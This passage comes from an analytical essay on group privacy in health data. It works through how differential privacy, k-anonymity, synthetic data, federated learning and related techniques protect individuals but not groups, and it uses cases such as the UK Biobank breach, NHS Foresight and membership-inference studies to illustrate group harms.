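| Mantelero's collective privacy | The tribe, as on older views of group privacy | The carriers as a group, or the wider public | The cluster, or consumers in general |
| The four-part right | The tribe, if it is organised enough | Each carrier, plus a share in mutual privacy | Each person in it, plus a share in mutual privacy |
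| Duty to the vulnerable | Not covered, since the argument is about clusters | No group right if they don't know they are a group, but others must not expose them to harm | No group right, but others must not expose it to harm |

The Havasupai tribe has the best claim to a group right to privacy, possibly even over inferences. The Havasupai have a council that can make decisions, and they went to court as a tribe as well as individually. The research on migration challenged their account of their own history, which matters to them as a people. It would still matter to their grandchildren after every present member had died, and one member who didn't care about it couldn't waive the objection for the rest. But a right to a say in such research could hardly stop historians from reaching the same conclusion from the records of neighbouring peoples.

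Not every people is organised in this way. The San may have just as strong an interest in what outsiders publish about their ancestry, but no single body speaks for all of them. This is a serious obstacle to their holding a group right under the will theory, though it needn't matter under the interest theory.

Carriers of a gene variant share it whether or not anyone looks for it, but many don't know they have it. Some may belong to a patients' association, which can have a right to keep what people say at its meetings from outsiders, but this wouldn't give it a right over what scientists learn about the variant. One carrier might also want as much research as possible in the hope of a treatment, while another would rather insurers never heard of the variant. A single right for all carriers would force the same answer on both. A family may be a more natural holder than the carriers as a whole,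 because one person's test can reveal a lot about her relatives, who can at least discuss it with each other.

The cluster has the weakest claim because it's hard to say what it is. Suppose a company's model puts 3,000 customers in "cluster 17" in March and charges them more. In April the company updates the model, and 900 of them drop out while 1,400 others come in. A tribe has its own rules about who belongs to it, but nothing settles whether the 3,500 customers now in cluster 17 are the same group with different members or a new group. If the March cluster had a right, the group that held it may no longer exist. The 900 who dropped out still paid the higher price in March, and each of them can complain about that as an individual.

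## Which privacy techniques protect groups, and which protect only individuals?

A hospital that wanted to respect a right to privacy would need a way to do so, whether the right belonged to G or to its members. Computer scientists have developed many techniques for using data without exposing the people in them. Nearly all of these try to stop outsiders from learning about individual patients. Some do this very well, but they would still let an insurer learn that about 30% of the patients in G have the condition. A few methods try to hide facts about groups instead. These tend to have greater drawbacks or weaker guarantees, and they hide the same facts from a clinic as from the insurer.

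### Differential privacy

A hospital that publishes only totals can still reveal information about a single patient. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes someone asking how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both answers cover a large number of people, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

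Differential privacy prevents this by making the published result partly random. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0, the data have no effect on the result, so the result is useless. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105). A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) explains that anyone who sees the result will draw essentially the same conclusions about a person whether or not her information was in the data, however much they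 already know about everyone else.

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one person's record, but not what it reveals about the world. Dwork and Roth discuss a smoker whose insurance premiums may rise because a medical database shows that smoking causes cancer. They accept that the study may have harmed him and that others now know more about him. But differential privacy doesn't count this as a leak of his information, because the study would have affected him in the same way if he hadn't taken part. Dwork (2011) points out that the finding can also help a smoker, by persuading her to join a programme to quit.

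In G's case, a patient couldn't lower the price by withholding her record, which earlier looked like a weakness of consent. Differential privacy can present much the same fact as a guarantee that taking part will hardly affect her, because staying out would hardly help her.

Differential privacy's definition of a breach suits its purpose, for much the same reason that smokers can't veto cancer research. But it rests on the disputed view that inferences about groups don't breach privacy, so a hospital can't settle that dispute by pointing out that its statistics are differentially private.

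### What the noise hides in the hospital example

Suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of patients in G who have the condition, which is 600, with ε set to 0.1. The standard method, described in course slides from Boston University, is the *Laplace mechanism*. It adds a random number, positive or negative, that is much more likely to be small than large. The scale of this noise is the most that one record can change the answer, divided by ε. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the scale is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

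Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times its scale, or 14 patients here, so the hospital might publish 588 or 611 instead of 600. If the insurer knows that G has 2,000 patients in the data, an error of 14 patients shifts its estimate of the 30% rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The estimate has a 99% chance of falling between 27.7% and 32.3%, and the insurer would raise its prices at either end of that range.

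The noise protects a single patient much better. Suppose the insurer knows whether every patient except Dana, who belongs to G, has the condition, and puts her chance of having it at 30%. It could work out Dana's condition by subtraction if it had the exact count. With the noisy count, it can't move its estimate below about 28% or above about 32%. So Dana is very well protected even against an insurer that knows this much, but the 30% it started from is the figure that G would like to hide.

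An ε of 0.1 is also strict by real-world standards. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.1 to above 18 in industry and government. At ε = 1, the noise in the hospital's count would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 patients, so the insurer would get an even more accurate figure. At ε = 18, one record could make a result up to about 66 million times as likely under the formula, so even Dana would have very little guaranteed protection.

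Differential privacy conceals small groups while exposing large ones, whether or not the groups want this. In the earlier example, four of the county's 400 tribal members were infected, a rate of 1%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 14 to that count would give the rate a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The same noise would barely change the rate among the other 40,000 residents, so health workers could easily miss the gap between the two groups. University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* notes that the method hides small groups' contributions by design, and calls it very hard to avoid excluding minorities.

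### A property called "group privacy"

Computer scientists also use the phrase "group privacy" for a mathematical property of differential privacy, which is different from both shared confidence and a group's inferential privacy. Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, lists it among the basic properties of the definition. It states how much protection is left when two datasets differ in k records instead of one:

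Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The proof is to change the records one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by at most (e^ε)^k = e^(kε).

For a family of four and an ε of 0.1, the factor is e^0.4, or about 1.5, which still gives the family some protection. For the 2,000 patients in G, it is e^200, a number with 87 digits, so a guarantee that a result is at most that many times as likely gives them no meaningful protection.

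The hospital could turn the calculation around and demand that the whole group get the protection that one patient had before. It would then have to set ε at 0.1 ÷ k, which multiplies the noise by k:

| People protected together | Factor if the noise has scale 10 | Scale needed to hold the factor to e^0.1 | Standard deviation of the error in G's 30% rate at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.7 percentage points |
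| 4 | 1.5 | 40 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 100 | about 22,000 | 1,000 | 71 percentage points |
| 2,000 | e^200 | 20,000 | 1,414 percentage points |

With noise of scale 20,000, the hospital might report that −15,000 or 23,000 of its 2,000 patients in G have the condition. Such a number would be useless to the insurer, but also to a clinic or a medical researcher.

A better method wouldn't solve this, because if a result is almost equally likely whatever all 2,000 patients' records contain, nobody can learn much about those patients from it. Even so, the noise would protect G only against inferences from this hospital's data. The insurer could still pay 200 volunteers from G for their records and estimate the rate from those.

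### k-anonymity

A dataset is *k-anonymous* if every combination of identifying details in it fits at least k people. To reach k = 10, a hospital might replace dates of birth with decades and postcodes with districts until every patient looked the same as at least nine others on those details. A neighbour who knew a patient's age and address could not then narrow the search to fewer than ten records.

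This may not protect even the patient. If all ten have the same diagnosis, the neighbour learns hers without knowing which record is hers. Dwork and Roth describe a similar problem at an urgent care centre whose records for a given day show only a few different complaints. Anyone who saw a neighbour go in that day could make a good guess about what was wrong.

K-anonymity can still protect individuals well. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011) proves that taking a random sample of the records and then making it k-anonymous in a suitably safe way satisfies a version of differential privacy. But this guarantee applies to each person's record, so it has the same limits for G.

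The hospital could achieve a very high level of k-anonymity without hiding anything about G. Suppose it released only whether each patient belongs to G and whether she has the condition. Every patient in G would share her only identifying detail with 1,999 others, so the release would be 2,000-anonymous, but the insurer could still count exactly 600 cases in G.

### Synthetic data and the expert panel

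*Synthetic data* are artificial records, which the hospital generates with a model trained on its real patients' records. The invented patients resemble the real ones overall, but none should correspond to a real person, although a model that fits its training data too closely may nearly copy one. A good model preserves the patterns that researchers want to study, so about 30% of the invented patients in G would have the condition.

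Pilgram and colleagues asked a panel of 13 specialists how to measure privacy in such data. The panel rated a list of statements in three rounds and saw a summary of everyone's ratings after each round. One statement was that inferring a sensitive fact about someone is a meaningful disclosure only if that person's record was in the dataset. According to the same statement, penalising accurate predictions about anyone else, labelled "group privacy", "requires a broader ethical framework". In the last round, 11 of the 13 agreed, one was neutral and one disagreed.

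All 13 endorsed a measure of disclosure that fits this view. The data holder tests how well the synthetic data predict a sensitive fact about people whose records went into the model, then about similar people whose records did not. The difference in accuracy counts as disclosure. If the insurer could predict the condition equally well for G's 2,000 patients and its 48,000 other members, the measured disclosure would be zero.

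The vote is good evidence that specialists agree about what their measurements are for, but weaker evidence about whether the insurer wrongs G. The organisers chose panellists for their technical expertise and did not include patients' representatives or members of ethics committees. They also defined privacy from the start as a matter of whether personal information gets out, leaving aside any harm that follows. Pilgram and colleagues still accept that releasing and analysing data can hurt people who were never in the dataset, and say that responsible data holders have to consider this too.

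### Federated learning

With *federated learning*, several hospitals can train a model together while each keeps its own patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its records and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, who combines them. Nobody has to build a central database that a thief could copy.

This changes where the calculation happens but may not change the result. Suppose five hospitals each have 400 of the 2,000 patients in G, including 120 with the condition. In the simplest kind of federated analysis, each hospital sends those two totals to the coordinator, who adds them up and gets 600 out of 2,000.

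Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, criticises the common practice of calling federated learning a privacy-enhancing technology. The method has no mathematical privacy guarantee of its own. The updates that hospitals send can contain traces of the original records, especially if there are few patients or the disease is rare. Lawyers still have to ask whether such updates are personal data. Hospitals can reduce the leakage with differential privacy or with *secure multiparty computation*, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the example, this second method could hide each hospital's 120 cases from the others, but everyone who received the joint result would still learn the 30%.

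Jacquemin mainly objects that discrimination and other harms to groups can occur even if all the data stay formally anonymous. The privacy label may make a project look ethically sound before anyone has asked how its results will affect the people they describe. This criticism of the label is fair, but it isn't a reason to prefer a central database, which would allow the same inferences and be easier to steal from.

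Jacquemin also thinks researchers have neglected a more promising feature of federated learning: institutions that keep their own records can share decisions about how to use them. For instance, one of the five hospitals could refuse to run the insurer's analysis, but the other four would still report 480 cases among 1,600 patients, which is also 30%.

### Group anonymity

Some methods are designed to hide facts about a group. *Data Group Anonymity* (Chertov and Tavrov, 2010) addresses a problem like the one with Strava's map. A public sample of the 2000 US census shows where people work and whether they are on active military duty. In the 16 coastal, border and island areas of California that Chertov and Tavrov examined, the sample includes 6,272 service members. Of these, 4,337 worked in just one area, which suggests that it contains a large base.

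To hide the base, Chertov and Tavrov use a mathematical tool called a wavelet transform to separate the series of 16 counts into a smooth overall shape and finer details. They change the shape, keep the details and rescale the result so that the total stays the same. In the new series, the area with the base has only 686 service members and another area has 704. The data holder then has to swap the workplaces of pairs of otherwise similar people so that the individual records match the new series. Chertov and Tavrov call this *group anonymity*.

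The hospital could do something similar for G. It could take 320 patients in G who have the condition and 320 patients outside G who don't, and swap their group membership in the records:

| | Patients | With the condition, true figures | With the condition, after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group G | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 280 (14%) |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 1,120 (14%) |

The insurer would now see no reason to charge people in G more, but a clinic would also see no reason to offer them more tests, and a researcher who trusted the data would publish a false finding. The hospital could warn people that it had altered the records, but it couldn't describe the changes in detail without revealing what it was hiding. If it used differential privacy instead, it could announce exactly how much noise it added, and researchers could allow for this.

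The method has other drawbacks. It sets no mathematical limit on what a determined reader could work out, for instance by comparing the altered census data with an older release or with Strava's map. The data holder has to know in advance which fact about which group to hide, so nobody can use it to protect a cluster that an insurer hasn't discovered yet. Chertov and Tavrov also suspect that finding the best swaps takes an impractical amount of computing for large datasets, and they leave finding faster methods to future work.

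Group anonymity makes most sense for information about something like a secret base, which an organised group already keeps confidential and outsiders have little legitimate need to know.

### Property inference and attribute privacy

A hospital may share a trained model instead of records. *Property inference* uses the model to work out a fact about its training data as a whole, such as the share of patients from G. An attacker can train many models on other data, some with few people from G and some with many, and look for consistent differences between the two kinds. The attacker then checks which kind the hospital's model resembles. Enough noise can stop membership inference, which tests whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The same noise may not stop property inference, because the share of patients from G depends on thousands of records.

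One defence is to change the mix of patients before training. The hospital could use all 2,000 patients from G and only 2,000 of the others. An attacker would then find the 50% share that the hospital chose and learn nothing about the true share of 20%. But leaving out 6,000 records could make the model less accurate for people outside G. Another defence is to let outsiders query the model without seeing its inner workings. The hospital can test whether this defeats the attacks it knows about, but a new attack might still succeed.

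Changing the mix also hides only the share of patients from G. If the model is built to predict the condition, it will still estimate the risk for people in G at about 30%, and the insurer can get that estimate by querying it.

*Attribute privacy* offers a formal guarantee. The data holder chooses a secret about the dataset, or about the population it came from, and adds enough noise to make any published result almost equally likely whichever value the secret has. For two possible values, a and b, the condition is

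Pr[M(D) ∈ S | the secret is a] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ S | the secret is b]

and the same with a and b exchanged. This resembles the formula for differential privacy, but it compares two facts about everyone instead of two versions of one person's record.

The more a published figure depends on the secret, the more noise it needs. Suppose the hospital wants to publish its total number of cases without revealing whether the rate in G is 30% or 10%, and the insurer already knows that there are 800 cases outside G. The total is 1,400 if the rate is 30% and 1,000 if it is 10%. To hide this difference of 400 at ε = 0.1, the hospital needs noise of scale 4,000, which makes the total useless. It could publish the patients' average height with hardly any noise if people in G are about as tall as everyone else.

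So attribute privacy can protect a group's secret with little loss of accuracy when the secret has little to do with what researchers want to know. But it requires the hospital to make assumptions about how membership of G relates to everything else in the data, and the guarantee may fail if those assumptions are wrong. Differential privacy doesn't depend on such assumptions.

### Demographic coherence

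*Demographic coherence* also involves groups, though mainly as a way of checking that a data release doesn't harm the people in it. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (Bun, Carmosino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a government that publishes records without names or locations to help researchers study disability. Someone trains a program on these records to predict who has a cognitive disability. The program is much more likely to recognize a person's disability if her record was in the release, so she could lose a job because she took part, even if nobody set out to identify her.

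Bun and colleagues' test splits a dataset at random into two halves, A and B. The data holder prepares a release from A alone, and someone uses it to build a predictor, which scores the people in both halves. The release passes if, for any predictor that could be built from it, the probability that the two sets of scores differ by α or more is at most β. The data holder chooses α and β, and smaller values make the test stricter. Bun and colleagues also compare scores within subgroups, because an average over the whole population could hide a serious problem for a minority.

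Bun and colleagues prove that every differentially private release meets the test to some degree, and that some releases that aren't differentially private also meet it. Data holders might therefore be able to pass it while losing less accuracy than they would with differential privacy. They present the test as one of several conditions a release should meet, so passing it doesn't show that a release is safe in every way.

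Demographic coherence wouldn't stop the insurer. Each half of the hospital's data would contain about 1,000 patients from G, about 300 of them with the condition. A predictor that gave everyone in G a score of 30% and everyone else 10% would produce almost identical scores in both halves. The test could show that taking part in research is riskier for patients from G than for others, but it doesn't limit what the research can reveal about G.

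### Controlling access instead

Altering the data can't stop the insurer from using the 30% figure without also stopping the clinic, because both need it. The hospital could instead control who calculates it and for what purpose. Agrawal, Singh and colleagues (2020) argue in *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* that large government databases need such controls as well as anonymisation, and that an independent regulator should oversee the controls. They regard people with authorised access as the biggest threat to privacy in public databases, since staff can use the data to profile groups as well as individuals.

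Under a system like this, the hospital could keep the records, run an analysis for the clinic and refuse to run one for the insurer. That would protect G as long as the clinic kept the result to itself. If the clinic published the 30% figure in a medical journal, the insurer could read it there.

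## How do group harms arise when health records are used to train machine learning models?

Two of Britain's largest collections of health data depend on this kind of control over access, and each was the subject of a dispute in 2025 or 2026 over who was using the data and for what. The collections show how a record gets from a clinic into a model and how little the usual safeguards address group profiles, although neither dispute was about groups.

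Usually, a doctor or nurse records a diagnosis, somebody removes the names, and researchers get permission to train a model on the records. Other people may then use the model to decide who gets a scan, a place on a care programme or an insurance policy.

Training models on health records can harm a group in three ways that are easy to confuse. Outsiders may find it easier to work out that its members' records were in the training data, which is a loss of individual privacy that affects some groups more than others. A program may infer who belongs to the group from data that don't mention it, which reduces the group's inferential privacy. Or a model may lead to worse decisions about the group, which is unfair but needn't involve privacy.

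### UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers. After a breach in April 2026, it published an investigation by its own committee, which also describes how its access rules had changed (UK Biobank, 2026). When researchers first got access in 2012, approved teams downloaded de-identified data and agreed by contract to delete them when their project ended. In 2020 UK Biobank set up an online platform for analysing whole genomes, and in 2024 it moved nearly all other work there too. But researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files also contained participants' records.

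On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff checked more than 160 listings and found three that seemed to offer participants' records. One described data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. According to the hospital involved, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything, though it couldn't independently verify much of what the hospitals told it.

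UK Biobank suspended the platform for all researchers worldwide at the British government's request. Its chief executive planned to reopen it gradually from September, at first without downloads (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). An outside security firm approved the platform in October, but according to the Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (Caixin, 2026), UK Biobank still needed permission from the government and the bodies that control national health data. *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (University of Manchester, 2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening".

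People disagree about how much danger the volunteers were in. The previous month, after *The Guardian* reported that researchers had accidentally posted participants' data online with their code, Collins (2026) had assured participants that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified" in 14 years. The campaign group medConfidential replies in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* that the lost data are still personal data, whatever UK Biobank calls them. Both could be right, because data can be identifiable even if nobody has yet used them to identify someone. UK Biobank's committee found little hard evidence about the risk of re-identification and recommended outside research on it.

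The remedy is to check everything that researchers take off the platform, first by hand and later with software. This check should stop anyone from taking out participants' records, but it isn't meant to stop group profiles. If UK Biobank held the hospital's data on G, a researcher could take out the 30% figure as an ordinary result and publish it. Most of the Xianyu listings offered only either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could already download.

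Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the breach to argue that oversight should continue after researchers get access to data, and that institutions should be accountable for what happens to the data later. Inoue is mainly concerned about participants' data leaving approved research. Continuing oversight could also protect groups, but only if someone tracked how people used the findings.

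### Foresight

Researchers at two London universities trained a model called Foresight on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England. It predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. ZME Science reports that the training data contained 10 billion events, including hospital visits, COVID-19 vaccinations and deaths. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes the hope that doctors could use such predictions to treat people earlier. The records stayed in a secure environment run by NHS England, which is in charge of England's health service.

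The dispute was about whether training the Foresight AI model fit the purpose for which the data had been collected. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that two doctors' organisations, the BMA and the RCGP, had not known that NHS England was training the model on family doctors' data collected for COVID-19 research. A committee of family doctors called for a pause and, according to RCGP (2025), asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the model would help predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which gives it some connection to the original purpose. NHS England paused the project anyway, and the case study still lists it as paused.

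In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential complains that the researchers announced success before anyone had checked a single result for release. It also worries that a very large model may contain patients' data in a form that nobody can inspect. The group would let researchers test such models inside the secure environment but take out only what they learn, for example that a drug works better for certain kinds of patients.

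Releasing a sentence about a drug instead of a huge file of numbers would protect individual patients well, since the sentence is much less likely to contain somebody's record. But "this drug works better for people in G" is still a group profile, though one that G's members would probably want doctors to have.

Foresight also differs from the hospital example because its data cover nearly everyone in England, so hardly anyone there could complain that predictions about them are based only on strangers' records. However, each patient's record is only one of 57 million and has almost no influence on the result.

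### Whose records are easiest to detect?

An outsider who can use a medical model may be able to work out whose records went into it. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study in *Nature*, measured this risk of membership inference patient by patient. They used seven datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
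| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Whether a skin condition was a benign growth, a malignant one or neither |
| FairVision | 30,000 eye images | 30,000 | Three eye diseases |
| EMBED | 480,323 mammograms | 23,253 | Breast density |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 heart recordings | 18,869 | Types of heart problem |
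| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Whether the hospital would admit the patient |

The attack works because a model is often slightly more confident about records it was trained on. Suppose an attacker has Dana's X-ray and wants to know whether a hospital trained its model on it. The attacker uses similar models to estimate how confident the hospital's model would be if it had been trained on the X-ray and if it hadn't, then compares both estimates with the model's actual confidence.

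To measure how well this could work, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. For each record they then calculated

θ = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ_in and σ_in are the average and standard deviation of the confidence scores from models trained on the record, μ_out and σ_out are the same measures for models not trained on it, and Φ turns the result into a probability. θ is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. A value of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and 1 means the attack always works. For example, if Dana's X-ray scores 2 on average in models trained on it and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, θ is about 0.92. If the averages are 1.1 and 1, θ is about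 0.56.

Most patients had a θ close to 0.5 but a few were close to 1, and reporting one figure for a whole dataset, as is usual, hides those few. If 9,900 patients had a θ of 0.5 and 100 had 0.99, the average would be only 0.505. Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, no patient reached 0.95 with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest model reported for that dataset. Some emergency patients remained easy to detect even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

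Knolle and colleagues then looked at the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency data, this group included records from Black patients 31% more often than the whole dataset did, and records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, 126% more often. Among the most exposed mammograms, those with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common as expected, although nobody had trained the models to look for cancer.

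Group size seems to explain part of this. Most groups with a large excess made up less than a fifth of their dataset, though the correlation between size and exposure was only weak to moderate. A model can learn what a typical healthy mammogram looks like from thousands of examples, but it may have to fit a rare one more or less individually. The figures describe only the most exposed records, so they don't mean that most patients on Medicaid are at high risk.

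The harm from discovering that a person's records were used to train a model depends on the dataset. The discovery reveals almost nothing if the data cover half the population, but if the model was trained only on cancer patients, it reveals that the person has cancer. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) similarly argues that detecting a person's presence in the training data isn't a privacy risk by itself. The attacker must also already have some of the person's medical data, and may well have learned more from those data than from the attack.

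This is an individual privacy problem that affects some groups more than others. Each patient on Medicaid can complain about her own exposure, and the attacker learns nothing about people on Medicaid in general. Differential privacy also made the attack less successful against individual patients, but it could not do the same against group profiling.

Still, the inequality could harm a group indirectly. Knolle and colleagues describe a possible vicious cycle in which minorities trust medical AI less and contribute less data, so models become even less accurate for them. In an interview with Physics World (2026), Knolle gives this as a reason for hospitals to adopt protections that few of them use. Nobody has yet shown that patients react this way, and most have probably never heard of membership inference.

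### Race in an X-ray

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images. This surprised many people because doctors can't see race in a chest X-ray. Askari and Golnari (2026) recount the finding in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* and add that it was hard to tell which part of an image revealed race.

A hospital can therefore delete race and names from its records and still release data from which a program can partly recover race. The X-ray acts as a proxy for race, like the postcode in the earlier example, but hospital staff can't see the link by looking at the image.

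Suppose that the hospital deletes group membership from its 10,000 records but includes X-rays, and an analyst has a program that can tell whether a patient is in G. The program is right for 90% of the patients in G and 90% of the others, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the condition. The analyst would get this:

| | Patients | With the condition | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
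| Program puts them in G | 2,600 | 620 | 24% |
| Program puts them outside G | 7,400 | 780 | 11% |

The difference is smaller than the true one, 30% against 10%, but still large. An analyst who knows how often the program makes mistakes can calculate the true figures with a little algebra. The program may often be wrong about Dana but still give an accurate profile of G, so it threatens the group's inferential privacy more than hers.

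Later work confirmed that the information is there but found it less decisive than it first seemed. Askari and Golnari tested how well a simple program could predict patients' characteristics from the numbers that three existing image models produce for each X-ray. On CheXpert, the program scored 0.89 to 1.00 for sex but only 0.68 to 0.78 for race, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program with scores as low as those for race would blur the difference between G and everyone else much more than the one in the example, but an analyst with enough records could still detect the difference.

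Askari and Golnari also tested whether the patients whose race, age or sex showed most clearly were the easiest to detect by membership inference. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the relationship was too close to zero to matter in practice. Patients with unusual findings were easier to detect, regardless of race, age or sex.

They then erased the demographic information that a simple program could use. For the model specialised in radiology, the simple program's score for race fell from 0.80 to 0.54, but a more flexible program still reached 0.67. Membership inference worked as well as before. The erasure did make some diagnoses fairer. With one image model, ill patients under 40 had been 17 percentage points more likely than those in the largest age group to be classified as healthy, and this gap fell to 5 points. A similar gap between Black and white patients also seemed to shrink, but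 the result was too uncertain to rely on.

Askari and Golnari tested only small programs added to existing models, on two sets of chest X-rays. Within those limits, their results are good evidence that protecting patients from detection, hiding a group and treating it fairly are separate tasks. They had no race labels for the second dataset, so they couldn't check whether Black patients fared worse in it. Leaving race out of a dataset makes it harder to check for discrimination, and a determined analyst may still be able to infer it.

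### When cost stands in for need

A model can also harm a group without revealing anything about it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to be referred for the extra care, according to the summary in *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China*.

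The cost of a patient's care depends on how much care they get as well as how ill they are. Two patients might have the same three chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs €10,000 a year. The other lives far from a hospital, can't easily take time off work and costs €6,000. If a programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above €8,000, it will accept the first patient and reject the second, even if the model's predictions are perfectly accurate.

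This harm arose because the designers chose the wrong thing to predict. It isn't a harm to group privacy in either sense, since nobody broke a confidence or needed to infer anything about Black patients as a group. The result would have been the same if every patient had consented to the use of her records. Deleting race wouldn't have helped either, because Black patients' past costs were already too low. To discover the problem, somebody had to know patients' race and compare how ill Black and white patients were at the same predicted cost.

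Later studies found that even models that predict disease directly can perform worse for some groups. Askari and Golnari cite a 2021 study in which programs that read chest X-rays missed disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients. They also cite a 2024 study which found that a program that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another, and their own two datasets showed quite different patterns. A hospital that wants to know whether a model serves G well therefore has to test it on its own patients from G.

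### The case for sharing more data

If hospitals share less data, such tests become harder to run and good models become harder to build. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argue that this would do more harm than the occasional failure of anonymity. Their main example of what sharing can achieve is MIMIC, a public database of more than 50,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Researchers have used it in thousands of publications, and it has inspired similar databases in other countries. In another case, researchers used mammograms from South Korea, the United States and Britain to build a program that detected breast cancer better than radiologists did, and that improved the radiologists' own results when they used it.

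To weigh these benefits against the harms, Seastedt and colleagues searched the medical literature for cases in which somebody re-identified a patient from open health data, and found very few. They also searched five years of stories from more than 10,000 American news outlets. Of 186 stories about re-identification, 143 discussed it only in theory, 20 reported research, and 23 described an actual case, none of which involved health data. Criminals who want medical records mostly hack into hospitals' servers, where the files still include names and financial details.

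Seastedt and colleagues acknowledge that re-identification is possible. They describe a program that could tell whether two chest X-rays belonged to the same person, even if taken years apart. But to identify the patient, an attacker would also need another copy of the X-ray with identifying details. They conclude that the risk will never be zero, that society should decide how much of it to accept, and that the law should punish people who re-identify patients instead of broadly limiting what others can share.

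Their argument from fairness is at least as important. Doctors around the world follow guidelines based largely on studies of white men in a few rich countries. Even within the United States, about 70% of the data in one analysis came from three wealthy states. Stricter privacy rules make sharing data more expensive. A hospital in Boston can afford lawyers and secure servers more easily than a clinic in Uganda, where the electricity may be unreliable. So a rule that protects everyone equally on paper could leave the clinic's patients out of the data, and their doctors would end up with models built for other people.

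Seastedt and colleagues admit that no data yet directly support this last claim. Rules aren't the only obstacle to sharing, since a clinic without electronic records has nothing to share. The team wants rich countries to help pay for electronic record systems, and wants indigenous peoples, poor city-dwellers and others to have a say in how the data are used. Its members included people from the hospital that supplied MIMIC's records and from a drug company, both of which have an interest in open data.

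Their search for victims also has an obvious weakness, since someone who re-identifies a patient to harm her has no reason to announce it. The more recent UK Biobank breach shows that criminals, or at least opportunists, see a market for de-identified records, but there is still no known case of anyone using those records to identify a volunteer. The shutdown stopped all research on the platform for months, and Collins extended every project by half a year to make up for it.

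For group privacy, the more important limit is that they searched only for re-identification. The insurer in the hospital example never identified anybody, so their search would have missed any number of insurers like it. Their evidence supports sharing data despite the risk to individuals, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the risk to groups.

### The dilemma for a small group

A small group seems to face a trade-off when its members' health records are used to train models, because the models will work better for them, but others can also profile them more accurately.

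Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a condition and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. A doctor who knows only that 14% of all patients have the condition would put the chance of illness after a positive result at 59%. If the doctor also knows that the rate in group G is 30%, they would put the chance for a patient in G at 79%, which might be enough to start treatment.

Small groups are often missing from the data. *Introduction to UK Biobank*, a researcher's notes from about 2020, reports that 94.5% of participants are white. All other ethnic groups in Britain together account for about 27,500 participants, and a group that makes up one participant in a thousand would have only 500.

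However, the insurer and the doctor don't need the same amount of data. If the true rate in G is 30%, the margin of error shrinks like this:

| Typical patients from G in the data | Margin of error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 percentage points |
| 200 | 6 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 2 percentage points |

The 200 volunteers in the earlier example gave the insurer enough data to set a higher price for G. A program that recognises the condition in X-rays, in all its forms and in patients of every age, may need many thousands of images. If most members of G stay out of the data, they may pay the higher price without getting better medical care.

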